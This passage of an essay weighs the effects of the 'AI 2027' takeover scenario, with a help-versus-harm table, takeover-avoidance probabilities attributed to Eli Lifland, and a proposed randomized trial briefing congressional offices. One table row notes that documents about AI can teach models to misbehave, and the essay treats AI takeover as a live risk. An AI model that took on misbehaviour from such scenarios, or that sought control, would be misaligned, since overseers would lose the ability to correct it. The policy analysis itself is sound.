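| Officials take loss of control seriously | Help | Vance read the story and didn't rule out a pause; Kokotajlo testified to senators | That the story changed Vance's view, or any vote |
| Forecasting improves | Help | Outsiders found errors, and the group paid for them and corrected its model | That better forecasts led to better decisions |
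| The race with China speeds up | Harm | Race talk, chip controls and military spending all came first | That the story's picture of China made officials more hostile |
| AI companies raise more money | Harm | OpenAI's $300 billion valuation came first | That the publicity helped later fundraising |
| Models learn to misbehave | Harm | Experiments show that documents about AI can change a model's behaviour | That one scenario measurably affects any real model |
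| Officials ignore the next warning | Harm | Krishnan dismissed imminent AGI; newspapers misreported the change of date | How many others have stopped listening, and for how long |

The documented effects are fairly small. The scenario got a hearing from powerful people and improved the forecasts, but its authors lost credibility with at least one adviser. The two effects that could matter most, a pause and a faster race, are opposites, and both are almost entirely guesses.

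Eli Lifland estimates the chance of avoiding an AI takeover at 72% under a verified deal with China, 45% under domestic regulation and 25% under an all-out race. These estimates allow a rough comparison of help and harm. If *AI 2027* moved one percentage point of probability from the race to the deal, it raised the overall chance of avoiding a takeover by 0.47 points. If it moved one point from regulation to the race, it lowered that chance by 0.2 points. On these figures, the harm cancels the help only if the story moved more than twice as much probability from regulation to the race as from the race to the deal.

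However, Lifland is one of the scenario's authors, and readers who think a race is fairly safe would put both numbers close to zero. They would care more about the lost credibility and any delay to useful technology.

The next group to write a scenario could replace some of the guesses about its effects with evidence. Before publishing, it could choose 60 of 120 willing congressional offices at random and brief only those. It would survey all 120 about which measures they support, once two weeks before the briefings and again two weeks after, and six months later it would compare which bills the two groups had backed. Both surveys have to be finished before publication, because once newspapers cover the scenario, the other 60 offices will hear about it too, as people who skipped *The Day After* heard about the film in 1983.
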